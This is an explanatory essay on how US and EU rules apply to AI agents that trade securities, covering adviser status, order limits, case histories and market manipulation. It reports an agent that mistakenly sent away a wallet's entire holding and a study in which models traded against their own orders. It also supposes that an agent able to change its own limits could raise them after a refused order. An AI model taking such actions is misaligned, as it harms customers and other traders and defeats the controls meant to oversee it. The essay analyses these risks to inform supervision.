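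Schwab advertised its automated advisory service as free of advisory and hidden fees. It moved clients' cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. If a client had $50,000 in the service, with a tenth of it in cash, and the bank earned two percentage points more on that cash than it paid out, Schwab would make $100 a year from the client.

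Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, said the amount of cash was really decided by "how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab's subsidiaries settled in June 2022 for $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in profits and interest, without admitting or denying the findings.

Ordinary testing would not have caught this, because the program did what Schwab designed it to do. A supervisor had to ask who chose the cash level and who gained from it. The same questions apply to any agent a broker offers. A broker that earns a share of the spread on each trade has a reason to write instructions that make its agent trade a little more often. With a language model, the bias could lie in a few words of the instructions or in the training examples, where it would be harder to find than a fixed percentage of cash. There is no evidence that Robinhood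 has done this, but an adviser would have to disclose the incentive as a conflict.

### Two Sigma and the weakness it knew about

Two Sigma manages money for large investors using statistical models. By March 2019, its employees had recognized that the models were vulnerable, in part because staff could change important settings in a database without restriction. The firm did not address the vulnerabilities until August 2023. In the meantime, one researcher made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, and the firm made investments it would not otherwise have made.

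In January 2025, two Two Sigma companies agreed to pay the SEC $90 million in penalties, again without admitting or denying the findings. They had already repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. Prosecutors indicted the researcher that September for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. According to Foley & Lardner (2025), he was accused of making further changes to hide the earlier ones when the firm began to uncover them.

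The SEC's case against Two Sigma rested on how the firm handled a known risk, and did not depend on its models being bad. Two Sigma's staff knew that anyone with access to the models could alter them, but the firm neither restricted that access nor adopted adequate procedures for dealing with the risk. By the same reasoning, an adviser that lets a language model trade would need to show what it did about risks that are well known in the industry, such as that the model may misread an order's size or obey instructions hidden in a web page.

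The SEC also charged Two Sigma with failing to supervise the researcher. As with brokers, that charge depends on a person having broken the law, so the SEC could not bring it if a model's behavior changed after an update and nobody had tampered with it. In that case, the SEC would have to rely on the duty of care and on the rule that advisers adopt and follow adequate compliance procedures, which apply whether a person or a program caused the problem.

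### When someone becomes an adviser

An adviser behind an AI agent would have to know the client, disclose its conflicts, keep its promises about the software and fix known faults. It would not have to guarantee good investments, and none of the four firms got into trouble because its software picked bad ones. Whether anyone owes these duties to a customer with a trading agent depends on the Act's definition of an adviser.

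Under the Investment Advisers Act, an investment adviser is a person in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Courts have also treated managing someone's investments as advising, so an adviser that buys shares for a client without first recommending them is covered. A "person" means a human being or a company, which excludes the AI agent itself.

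The definition of an investment adviser is broad, but Congress excluded several groups from it. The exclusion that matters most to software companies covers the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication of "general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

The SEC revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after he was convicted of several offenses, including taking a client's money. He kept publishing newsletters with market commentary and stock recommendations, and the SEC sued to stop him. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe because his newsletters were genuine commentary, not paid promotion, and he offered them to the public regularly instead of timing them to particular market events. Above all, they were impersonal, since every subscriber received the same advice regardless of what they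 owned.

Three justices agreed with the result for a different reason. They thought Lowe was an adviser under the Act, but that the First Amendment prevented the government from barring him from publishing. Justice White distinguished publishing from taking personal charge of a client's affairs and exercising judgment based on that client's needs.

Two services could use the same language model. One writes a report on chip stocks every Monday and sends it to all its subscribers. That service fits the publisher's exclusion in the Investment Advisers Act well, and it should not matter that a program wrote the report. The other connects to a customer's brokerage account, finds that 40% of the portfolio is in chip stocks, and proposes selling 25 shares of XYZ. This advice goes only to that customer, depends on what the customer owns, and arrives when the market moves, so the service seems to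 fail the test in *Lowe v. SEC* at almost every point.

A retirement calculator gives each user a different answer, yet few people think of its maker as the user's adviser. The software company can reasonably compare its program to a calculator when the user supplies the numbers and the program applies a formula that anyone could check. The comparison is much weaker when the program reads the account, chooses the stock and recommends a trade. The company can also point out that the customer decided to connect the account and ask about chip stocks, but that doesn't settle whether the company is an adviser, because clients of human advisers usually start the conversation too.

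The publisher exclusion looks even weaker if the agent also places the trade. In 2006 the SEC settled a case against Weiss Research, a newsletter company whose subscribers could have brokers automatically place the trades it recommended. The SEC found that Weiss had acted as an unregistered adviser, though its recommendations were the same for everyone. In a futures case, *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court held that a company selling a program that produced buy and sell signals had to register as a trading adviser. The company had told customers to follow the signals without using their own judgment.

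### The developer, the broker and the maker of an add-on

Even if an agent gives investment advice, it isn't obvious who the adviser is. Lawyers from Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog after Robinhood's launch, said it could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to users. They expected the SEC to settle the question case by case through enforcement, with litigation that could last years.

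A company such as OpenAI accepts payment for ChatGPT, which will discuss whether to sell a particular stock. OpenAI's best defense against being treated as an adviser is that it sells a general-purpose tool and is not in the business of advising on securities. However, SEC staff wrote in 1987 that a firm can be in that business if it gives specific investment advice on more than rare and isolated occasions, and ChatGPT does so constantly. Taken literally, the 1987 test would make OpenAI a fiduciary to everyone who asks about a stock, with a duty to inquire into their finances. Regulators probably don't want that result, and it would make little sense for a customer who only asked the model to carry out a fixed rule. The case for treating a developer as an adviser is much stronger if it markets a version of its model for managing investments.

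The broker has its own exclusion, for advice that is "solely incidental" to its business as a broker and for which it receives no special compensation. When a customer uses an outside agent, the broker can answer that it gives no advice at all. That answer is harder to accept when the broker sets up the agent in its own app. The SEC stated in 2019 that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account isn't giving merely incidental advice. If a customer has switched off approvals and told Robinhood's in-app agent to build a portfolio, that agent has nearly unlimited discretion. Robinhood would say that the customer still holds the discretion and exercises it through a tool.

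A broker can also lose the exclusion through its fees. The spread it earns on trades is ordinary brokerage income, but a monthly charge for an agent's stock picks would look like special compensation for advice. Robinhood is the most plausible adviser of the three for the in-app agent with approvals switched off, because it controls most of the system around the model. It already owns a registered adviser, so it could offer the same agent through that company and accept the duty.

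The makers of add-ons are the most varied group. One that sells an agent a feed of prices isn't advising anyone. One that sells the same weekly list of stocks to every subscriber resembles Lowe, as long as the customer decides whether to act on it. If the agent buys the listed stocks without asking, the maker starts to resemble Weiss, particularly if it helped arrange the automatic trading. If the add-on also reads the customer's holdings to decide how many shares to buy, the maker has only a weak claim to a publisher's defense. The maker may not know which situation it is in, because the customer decides whether the agent asks for approval. A small company that sells a $15 list of stocks could become a fiduciary when a customer changes a setting in someone else's app. Regulators would need to avoid that result, perhaps by looking at how the maker designed and advertised the add-on.

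### What the SEC has said so far

The SEC has come close to this question without answering it. Brian Daly, director of its investment management division, discussed AI in a February 3, 2026 speech about advisers and investors. Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports his view that fears of liability are slowing the use of AI but "should not be insurmountable". According to Charltons Quantum, he also raised the idea of replacing a fund's static PDF prospectus with an interactive AI agent trained on the official documents, and asked whether such an agent would require registration as an adviser and how anyone would supervise it. The registration question is more pressing for software that picks stocks than for software that only explains a prospectus.

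In June 2026, seven members of the House, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, asked the SEC when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as an adviser or broker, and whether those who provide such agents would owe users fiduciary duties (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked for answers by July 31. They also urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in software that brokers and advisers use with investors, which the SEC withdrew in June 2025. The proposal would have required firms to eliminate such conflicts or neutralize their effects, whereas disclosure alone is often enough today.

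The closest thing to a test is a staff statement of April 13, 2026 on crypto trading, which describes when a company can offer a website or app that helps people prepare trades from their own digital wallets without registering as a broker. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the statement isn't binding and lasts only five years. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the activities it excludes include making investment recommendations, giving advice and routing orders. The statement doesn't cover ordinary shares or decide who is an adviser. But if the staff drew a similar line for stocks, a company that only passed on a customer's instructions would be much safer legally than one whose agent suggested what to buy.

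## Spending caps and order limits

While regulators work out who counts as an adviser, a customer with an outside agent relies mostly on limits. The most visible is the spending cap, which limits the money the agent can reach. A customer who puts $5,000 into an agent account sets the cap at that amount. In June, Robinhood's guide to trading with an agent listed no limit on the size or number of an agent's orders, or on how much it could lose in a day. The company presumably runs some checks that customers don't see, as the Market Access Rule requires, but the guide describes none that a customer can set.

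### What each limit bounds

An order limit restricts the size, price, number or combined value of orders. A limit on order size stops an agent from buying 2,500 shares of XYZ at once instead of 25, but not from buying 25 shares a hundred times. A limit on order rate stops a program stuck in a fast loop. A position limit restricts how much of one stock the account may hold, so it bounds the damage if XYZ collapses, unless the agent has also bought five similar companies that collapse with it. A limit on combined exposure, like the one in the Market Access Rule, also counts open orders.

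A loss limit halts trading once the account has lost a set amount, but the actual loss can be larger. If the limit is 5% a day and XYZ publishes bad results overnight, the stock may open 30% lower, and the software can act only after the loss. Someone also has to decide what happens to the holdings when trading halts, because selling everything makes a temporary drop permanent, while keeping everything may let the loss grow.

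### A day of round trips

Suppose an agent has $5,000, can reuse the proceeds of a sale at once, and trades a stock whose price never moves. It makes a round trip, buying the stock and selling it again, every minute for the 390 minutes that US exchanges are open. Each round trip costs 0.05%, equivalent to a one-cent gap between the buying and selling prices of a $20 share.

Each round trip costs 0.05% of the account's balance, starting with $2.50 on the first. After 390 round trips, the account ends the day with $5,000 × 0.9995³⁹⁰, or about $4,114. The agent has lost $886, or 17.7%, and has traded about $3.5 million of stock, counting both purchases and sales. (If the customer kept topping the account up to $5,000, the agent would trade $3.9 million and lose $975.) The agent never breached its cap, because it never held more than $5,000 of stock.

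The loss depends on what the agent trades. In a fund priced at $500 a share with a one-cent gap, the same day of trading would cost $39. In XYZ, at $10 a share with a two-cent gap, it would cost about $2,710, more than half the account. Market makers often fill small orders at slightly better than the displayed price, which would reduce all of these figures. Few people would trade this way by hand, but an agent might if a customer told it to take quick profits all day.

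The table applies seven limits to the original agent, at settings that a cautious customer might find reasonable.

| Limit | Setting | Effect on this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Funds | $5,000 | None |
| Order size | $5,000 per order | None |
| Position | $5,000 in one stock | None |
| Order rate | 10 orders a second | None, since it sends two a minute |
| Combined exposure | $5,000, including open orders | None |
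| Daily loss | 5% of the account | Stops it at about 11:13 a.m., after 103 round trips and a loss of $251 |
| Daily turnover | $50,000 of purchases and sales | Stops it after five round trips and a loss of about $12.50 |

Most of these limits cap how much the agent has at stake at one moment, which is never more than $5,000. The agent loses money by trading too often, so only limits on daily totals can limit these losses. A turnover limit works especially well because trading costs rise with turnover. It would make a good default for a beginner's agent account, and customers with a reason to trade more could raise it.

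### Settlement and day-trading rules

Whether an agent could trade like this depends on the type of account. In a cash account, where the customer can't borrow, the Federal Reserve's Regulation T requires customers to pay for shares in full before selling them. Money from a sale arrives one business day later. The agent could buy with its $5,000 at 9:30, sell at 9:31, and buy again with the money it was owed, but it would have to hold the new shares until that money arrived the next day. It could therefore make about one round trip a day, at a cost of $2.50, so 390 round trips would take about a year and a half. A customer who breaks the rule can lose, for 90 days, the right to buy with money that hasn't arrived yet.

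To reuse sale proceeds freely, the agent needs a margin account, in which the broker can lend money against the customer's holdings. Until this year, another rule would have stopped it there. Schwab's *SEC Approves Scrapping $25,000 Day Trader Minimum* explains that a customer who made four or more day trades (buying and selling the same stock on the same day) within five business days became a "pattern day trader" and had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. The agent in the example would have made four day trades in four minutes, losing $10.

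FINRA (2026) called its old day-trading margin requirements outdated and replaced them from June 4, eight days after Robinhood launched its agent accounts. The change removed every day-trading concept from FINRA's margin rule, according to the law firm WilmerHale's note *SEC Approves Amendments to FINRA Rule 4210* (2026). Brokers have until October 20, 2027 to switch, so some may still count day trades, but Schwab planned to stop on June 8.

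The new standard limits borrowing. As Orrick's *FINRA replaces day trading margin requirements with new intraday margin standards* (2026) describes it, a margin account must hold enough of the customer's own money for its market exposure at any point during the day. An agent that trades only the customer's $5,000 always meets the standard, however often it trades. Brokers may check accounts in real time or once at the end of the day, but a broker that checks at the end of the day won't learn about excessive borrowing in the morning until after the market has closed.

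There were good reasons to drop the old rule. It could penalize people with small accounts for selling a falling stock on the day they bought it, while anyone with $25,000 could trade all day. But it also incidentally limited how often a small customer's agent could trade on margin, and the new standard has no such limit.

### Borrowing and options

Borrowing weakens the cap. Customers can generally borrow up to half the price of the shares they buy, so $5,000 can buy $10,000 of stock. If the stock falls 60% overnight, the shares are worth $4,000 and the customer still owes the broker $5,000. Selling everything would leave the customer $1,000 in debt, on top of losing the original $5,000. Borrowing the maximum also doubles trading costs relative to the customer's own money. An agent that did so for each of the 390 round trips would lose about $1,615 in the day.

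An agent that only buys options still can't lose more than the $5,000, but trading options often costs more than trading shares because the gap between buying and selling prices is often much wider. If an option costs about $1 and the gap is five cents, fourteen round trips with the whole account lose about half of it. Selling options can lose far more. Someone who sells the right to buy 100 shares of XYZ at $10, without owning the shares, owes $4,000 if XYZ jumps to $50. Robinhood warns that certain complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment.

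In a cash account that holds only shares, a cap reliably limits the customer's loss, even if nobody understands the model. The customer has little other protection. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) notes that the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers' assets when a US broker fails, does not cover losses from an agent's bad trades at a healthy broker.

The cap doesn't protect anyone outside the account. If a thousand customers had $5,000 each, $5 million in total, and their agents all traded like the one in the example, the agents would trade about $3.5 billion a day while every account stayed within its cap. The cap also doesn't stop an agent from ignoring its instructions or placing orders that mislead other traders.

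### The agent that sent everything

A deposit limits the loss only if nothing else of value gets into the account. On February 22, 2026, an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger on X a few hundred dollars' worth of a cryptocurrency and sent its entire holding instead. Finder reports the agent's own figure for the amount, about a quarter of a million dollars. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who built the agent, gave a first-hand account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, under the name pashpashpash. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values the transfer at about $441,000 but reports that the recipient sold the tokens for around $40,000. The token was so thinly traded that nobody could have sold the whole holding at the market price.

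Pash gave the agent a crypto wallet containing $50,000 and, according to SolanaFloor, told it to make no mistakes. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and sent its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought small amounts of the token and gave them to people who begged for money online.

Then the agent's session crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent read its old conversations and resumed the habit, but the new session had no record that the wallet already held 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 worth, checked the balance after the purchase instead of before, assumed it had just bought all 52 million, and sent them.

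The agent gave away nine times what Pash had deposited, by his valuation. The publicity brought in trading fees, and the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day, so he did not end up poorer. Ordinary customers can't count on that. The instruction to make no mistakes did not prevent this one, but a limit of $1,000 per transfer would have if the wallet's software had enforced it.

Robinhood's agents could not have made exactly this mistake with the tools the company listed in June, since none of those tools sends money or shares out of the account. But suppose a customer already owns 2,500 shares of XYZ, and an agent that has lost its record of yesterday's trades is told to sell the 25 it bought. It could sell all 2,500. A spending cap would not stop it, because selling doesn't spend any money.

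### Hard blocks and soft warnings at Citigroup

Besides hard blocks, professional firms use soft warnings, which a person can override. Citigroup's London trading arm used both, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how they affected one order on May 2, 2022.

A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order system accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. At about $7,684 a unit, that created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked the size in a field that multiplied the units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of minus one and the field showed minus 58 million, which was the number the trader expected except for the minus sign.

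A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible unless the trader scrolled down. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. These cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion because each was for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares. The rest were soft warnings. Citigroup had set one at $100 million for the whole basket, but the system could not display the basket's value without the price data. The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading them all. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

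The remaining orders went to an algorithm designed to sell them in small pieces over the day, which helped contain the damage. Other automatic controls rejected or suspended most of them. The trader spotted the error after about 14 minutes and cancelled the rest, but Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

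The bank's monitoring teams did not catch the error in time. The team that normally watched these orders was short-staffed because of scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A separate team, whose software filtered out 226 of the 234 notices of suspended orders, raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The FCA's main criticism was that London had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. London adopted the same limit eleven days after the incident. It would have cancelled the whole $444 billion basket, but it is nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell. A $580 million basket, created by typing one extra zero, would pass the limit, and catching the mistake would again depend on soft warnings.

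An AI agent could have processed all 711 lines, which is an argument for soft warnings when software is trading. Robinhood's order-simulation tool relies on the same idea. The argument has limits, because the human trader was also wrong about the order's size, and the screen seemed to confirm the mistake. Lobstar Wilde's balance misled it in much the same way. A model that has misread 25 shares as 2,500 may take a large-order warning as consistent with its instruction and go ahead. A hard block works regardless of what the trader or model has misread.

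Hard blocks also stop orders that customers want, such as moving $30,000 into a single fund. In agent accounts, a broker could make the limit hard for the agent but let the customer lift it in person.

### Limits that nobody lowers

Citigroup's limits needed supervision too. Its trading software suspended an order if the stock's price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, as the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 incident. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

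The Prudential Regulation Authority also reported that between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that quoted prices to clients, without the approval that the bank's policy required. The traders did not know they needed it. In January 2021 the bank switched off some checks that another system already performed, and a software bug also disabled its check for duplicate orders. In May, one client's order turned into 1,066,493 orders at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed before the bank did, because the disabled check raised no alerts in the bank's monitoring.

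Merrill Lynch's order limits were ineffective from the start. To comply with the Market Access Rule, the firm set hard blocks on each order's size, value and price, and on duplicate orders. Senior managers chose many of the thresholds, according to *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a summary on the legal blog SEC Actions. In July 2011, most orders from the unit that traded shares for institutions had a value limit of $250 million and a share limit of between 5 million and 25 million.

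The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, for which Merrill Lynch allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, more than 60 days of trading. Errors by the firm disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In April 2013 it entered a client's order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, a software company, using the wrong algorithm, and the price fell more than 99% in under two seconds. In September 2012 a trader sent an order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market all at once instead of spreading it over the day as the client had asked, and the price rose 4%.

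In both cases the client had ordered that number of shares, and Merrill Lynch's mistake was in how it sent them. A sensible limit therefore has to depend on how much of a stock the market can absorb at once. After the SEC began investigating, Merrill Lynch cut some of its limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. It paid the SEC $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the Market Access Rule, without admitting or denying the findings. Six exchanges fined it a further $3 million (Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq, *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*, 2016).

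Merrill Lynch had periodically reviewed its controls and concluded that they worked as expected. The software would have blocked an order above the threshold, but the reviews did not consider whether the thresholds were low enough to be effective. Firms have an understandable reason to set limits high, because clients complain when a block stops a legitimate order.

Brokers with agent accounts will face the same pressure, and they have little trading history on which to base better limits. The customer's instruction is often a better guide. If the instruction is to buy $100 of a stock after each 2% drop, the customer could have the broker refuse any purchase by the agent above $100 without affecting the strategy. An instruction to build a portfolio of little-known AI suppliers doesn't imply such an obvious limit, but the customer could still set a maximum for each company and for daily turnover.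 The broker's servers would have to enforce these limits, and the agent must have no tool for changing them. Otherwise, it could respond to a refused order by raising the limit and trying again.

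## Market manipulation that nobody intended

Spending caps and order limits mainly protect the customer's own money. Other traders can still lose if an agent's orders give them a false picture of the market, and it doesn't take much money to create one.

### Spoofing and wash trading from a small account

An exchange's order book lists the buy and sell orders waiting to trade. Traders watch it because a long queue of buyers suggests that the price may rise. Spoofing means placing an order while planning to cancel it before anyone can trade with it. The order makes demand or supply look larger than it is, and other traders may change their prices in response.

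A small account can distort the visible demand for a stock that few people trade. Suppose the orders waiting to buy XYZ total 300 shares. An agent with a $5,000 cap can more than double that demand by bidding $10 each for another 400 shares. When it cancels the order, the $4,000 behind it becomes available again, so the agent has spent nothing and stayed within its cap. A daily turnover limit wouldn't stop this either, because cancelled orders don't count towards turnover.

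Wash trading means trading with yourself, which makes a stock look more heavily traded than it is. If an account holds 25 shares of XYZ and $250 in cash, and buys its own shares for $250, it ends up with the same shares and the same cash, minus any costs. In a margin account it could repeat this for hours. A turnover limit would eventually stop it, but a cap would not. In 2021 the SEC charged two private individuals with buying and selling options between their own accounts to collect payments that exchanges make for certain orders.

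An AI agent could accidentally trade with itself or appear to be spoofing. Suppose an agent leaves an order to buy XYZ at $9.95, and its session then crashes. The new session has no record of the order, and the agent, now expecting the price to fall, offers to sell its shares at $9.95. Unless the broker or the exchange blocks the match, the account trades with itself. Another agent might place and cancel a dozen orders in ten minutes because each new headline changes its forecast, and this can look just like spoofing to anyone watching the order book.

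### Intent in US law

The Commodity Exchange Act, the futures statute, has banned spoofing by name since 2010. It defines spoofing by the trader's "intent to cancel" an order before it trades. In guidance on the ban, the CFTC (2013) concluded that a violation requires some degree of intent "beyond recklessness", so accidental, negligent and even reckless trading is not spoofing. The CFTC rejected commenters' requests to also require an intent to mislead. Even a single order can be spoofing if the trader already planned to cancel it when placing it.

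Requiring intent makes sense because honest traders also cancel orders all the time. Trade associations warned the CFTC that without a test of motive, legitimate trading would look the same as the banned kind. For example, a trader might order more than necessary to be sure of covering a risk, then cancel the rest. The CFTC responded that it would consider the market context, the trader's pattern of trading and how often the orders were filled.

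This approach has worked for conventional algorithms because someone decided what the program would do. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, in the first criminal trial under the spoofing ban. His programs placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys.

When an AI agent manipulates a market, there may be no person who intended it. Suppose a customer types "take quick profits in XYZ", and the model starts placing and cancelling orders. The customer never planned to cancel anything, and the engineers who trained the model have never heard of XYZ. The model's log might contain a plan to place an order and withdraw it once the price moves, but the model is not a legal person. A court could treat the log as evidence of what happened and still find that nobody had the required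 intent.

Contract terms may settle who pays, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the customer had the intent the offense requires. Husch Blackwell lawyers writing on LexBlog read Robinhood's "assume all risk" wording as suggesting that the customer is responsible for civil, regulatory and even criminal violations by the AI. Robinhood's agreement for employees testing its in-app agent explicitly covered unintended manipulation.

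Lawyers point out that two CFTC rules against manipulation raise the same difficulty, since both depend on the trader's state of mind. Rule 180.2 bans price manipulation, and the CFTC has traditionally had to show that the trader meant to create an artificial price. Rule 180.1, which bans manipulative schemes and fraud, is easier to apply because it also covers recklessness. The CFTC's 2013 guidance describes recklessness as a departure from ordinary care so extreme that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing.

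A customer who reads in the log that the agent keeps faking demand for a futures contract, and lets it run for another week, might well meet that standard. A customer who never opens the log is probably just careless, so the rule gives customers little reason to look. Courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but it would be hard to prove that someone skipped a long log to avoid learning what was in it.

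For shares, the Exchange Act similarly bans wash trades made to create a false appearance of active trading, so the ban doesn't cover accidental matches. FINRA's rules generally treat unintentional self-trades as genuine, but require brokers to have procedures to prevent a pattern of them by a single algorithm. FINRA wrote that requirement with brokers' own trading desks in mind, and it is unclear whether it extends to a customer's agent.

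### What the futures regulator has said about AI

In Staff Advisory 24-17 (CFTC, December 2024), the CFTC's staff reminded exchanges, brokers and other firms the agency oversees that their existing duties apply whether they run AI themselves or use another company's. Exchanges must keep enough staff and resources to monitor trading, and the CFTC's staff expected AI to help exchanges detect abuses such as wash trading.

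The advisory doesn't discuss spoofing or explain how to establish intent when software makes the decisions. It creates no new rules and gives only the staff's views. It is also addressed to regulated firms, so it offers no guidance to a customer whose agent trades futures through a broker such as Webull.

The CFTC has since asked who is responsible for what trading agents do, but has not answered the question. At a forum on October 28, 2026, its chairman, Michael Selig, said the current framework assumes that regulators can identify each market participant and its role, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). Agents that hold assets and trade for their users complicate that. Selig promised a "grounded" approach and invited the industry's views, as Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports.

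### Rules that don't depend on intent

Regulators can avoid the problem of intent by charging a firm with poor supervision. FINRA can do this under Rule 3110 even if nobody broke another rule, and the CFTC has a similar rule for the firms it registers. The SEC's charge of failure to supervise is less useful here because it requires a person to have broken the law, and nobody has if the manipulation was unintended. These supervision rules apply only to regulated firms, not to their customers.

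The futures statute also contains a trading offense that does not require intent. It bans buying at a price above the lowest available offer, or selling below the highest available bid, and the CFTC considers the trader's motive irrelevant. The ban has little effect on agents because it applies only to traders who choose which bid or offer to accept, and on most electronic exchanges the matching software selects it.

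Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, an order can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The definition covers algorithmic orders and cancellations, and the regulator doesn't have to prove intent to mislead for this kind of manipulation. A trader has a defence if it can show that it had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. EU law requires criminal penalties only for serious and intentional cases, so an accident would normally lead to an administrative penalty at most.

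This approach suits AI agents better, since a regulator can act on the orders without deciding whose intention they express. It can also be harsh. Someone with $2,000 in an agent account could become a market abuser because a model reversed its decisions too often. Regulators have discretion over penalties, so in such a case they could sensibly stop the agent first and fine the customer only if the trading continued.

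### Two models on a simulated exchange

There is still little evidence of how often AI agents break conduct rules by accident. The most direct evidence comes from *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, November 2026), an experiment with 1,680 trading sessions on a simulated exchange using two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own open orders and completed trades, and the reasons for any rejected orders, then replied with new orders. In half the sessions, its task was to buy 40 lots (bundles of a fixed size) cheaply. In the other half, it had to act as a market maker, posting orders to buy and sell without holding or owing more than 30 lots. Both tasks are legitimate. The researchers varied the pre-trade controls and, in some sessions, added a one-sentence reminder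 about conduct to the instructions. Software then checked the orders for self-trades and several patterns associated with spoofing.

Neither model triggered an alert on the buying task. On the market-making task, every alert came from an agent trading against its own order. With no controls and no reminder, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. Haiku did so in 3 of its 240 sessions without controls, counting sessions with and without the reminder. Sonnet traded more actively than Haiku, which gave it more opportunities to make this mistake. Each model's input included its own open orders, so missing information doesn't explain the self-trades.

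The pre-trade controls removed every alert, as they were certain to do, because they reject any order that would trade against the account's own orders. The result therefore doesn't show that the models became more careful. The controls also reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills, the smaller of the amounts it bought and sold, by about 15%. Of its 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a limit on how many different prices it could quote at once, and only 16 would have been self-trades. Blocking only self-trades would have removed every alert in the study and probably reduced fills by less.

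The reminder was less reliable. It reduced Sonnet's self-trading from 10 of 30 sessions to 2, with no detectable drop in trading. Haiku, which rarely self-traded, traded less after the reminder and showed no measurable improvement.

Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy, and it declined in all 240 rounds, though they tried only one prompt. Training a model to refuse manipulation may stop a customer who asks for it, but it doesn't prevent the model from trading with itself by mistake.

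The experiment covers two models from one company, short sessions and artificial prices, and Sonnet's rate of 10 in 30 comes from a small sample. Most customers don't ask their agents to make markets. An ordinary instruction, such as buying 25 shares of XYZ, is closer to the buying task, which raised no alerts. The results suggest the risk is concentrated in agents that keep buy and sell orders open at the same time, and a broker can easily identify those agents. Brokers should at least block self-trades by agents, since customers have no legitimate reason to want them.

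The alert rules don't estimate intent, so they can only flag trading that someone should examine. Checking orders one at a time also misses their combined effect. For both reasons, someone has to review an agent's trading afterwards.

### Who could watch afterwards

Only the customer is sure to know the original instruction, and the customer can also see the agent's orders at every broker it uses. But Robinhood's notifications cover completed trades, and spoofing consists largely of orders that are never filled. Few customers could tell a suspicious pattern of cancellations from a harmless one, and a customer who profits from the pattern has no financial reason to question it.

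The broker has a better record, because every order and cancellation passes through its server. It already has to check its customers' trading for manipulation, and in the EU it must report suspicious orders to the regulator, including cancelled ones. But a broker sees only its own customers' orders. If a customer runs agents at two brokers and the agents happen to trade with each other, neither broker sees both sides.

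False alarms are the broker's other problem. One detector that Nandi and colleagues tested flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large market maker, a simple program they had written to trade legitimately. If a detector flagged only 1% of Robinhood's roughly 200,000 agent accounts each day, Robinhood's staff would have about 2,000 cases to review. Software could sort most of them, and the agents' tool calls might help. For example, an agent that checked the news before each cancellation probably had an innocent reason to cancel.

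An exchange sees both sides of every trade on its own venue, whichever brokers sent the orders. That makes it the natural supervisor for futures, which trade mainly on the exchange that lists them, but less suited to shares, because about half of US volume trades off-exchange. The exchanges and FINRA built the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared database, to follow share and options orders across brokers and venues. It can reveal patterns no single broker could see, but it doesn't contain the customer's instructions. The CFTC, which oversees futures, is developing its own AI tools, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

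*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes dividing supervision into four layers. Software beside each model would enforce limits within milliseconds, and the firm would combine the results and apply its policies. Regulators would run their own agents on anonymized data from many firms to look for collusion or instability, and outside auditors would check the system. The paper's case study is spoofing that emerges among several trading agents.

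The proposal assumes that a firm controls the model. A broker could build the first two layers for an in-app agent, but an outside agent runs on another company's servers, and the broker can monitor only what reaches its own servers. The regulator's layer would work for both kinds of agent, but its data would be anonymized, so the regulator would have to ask the broker whose agent it was.

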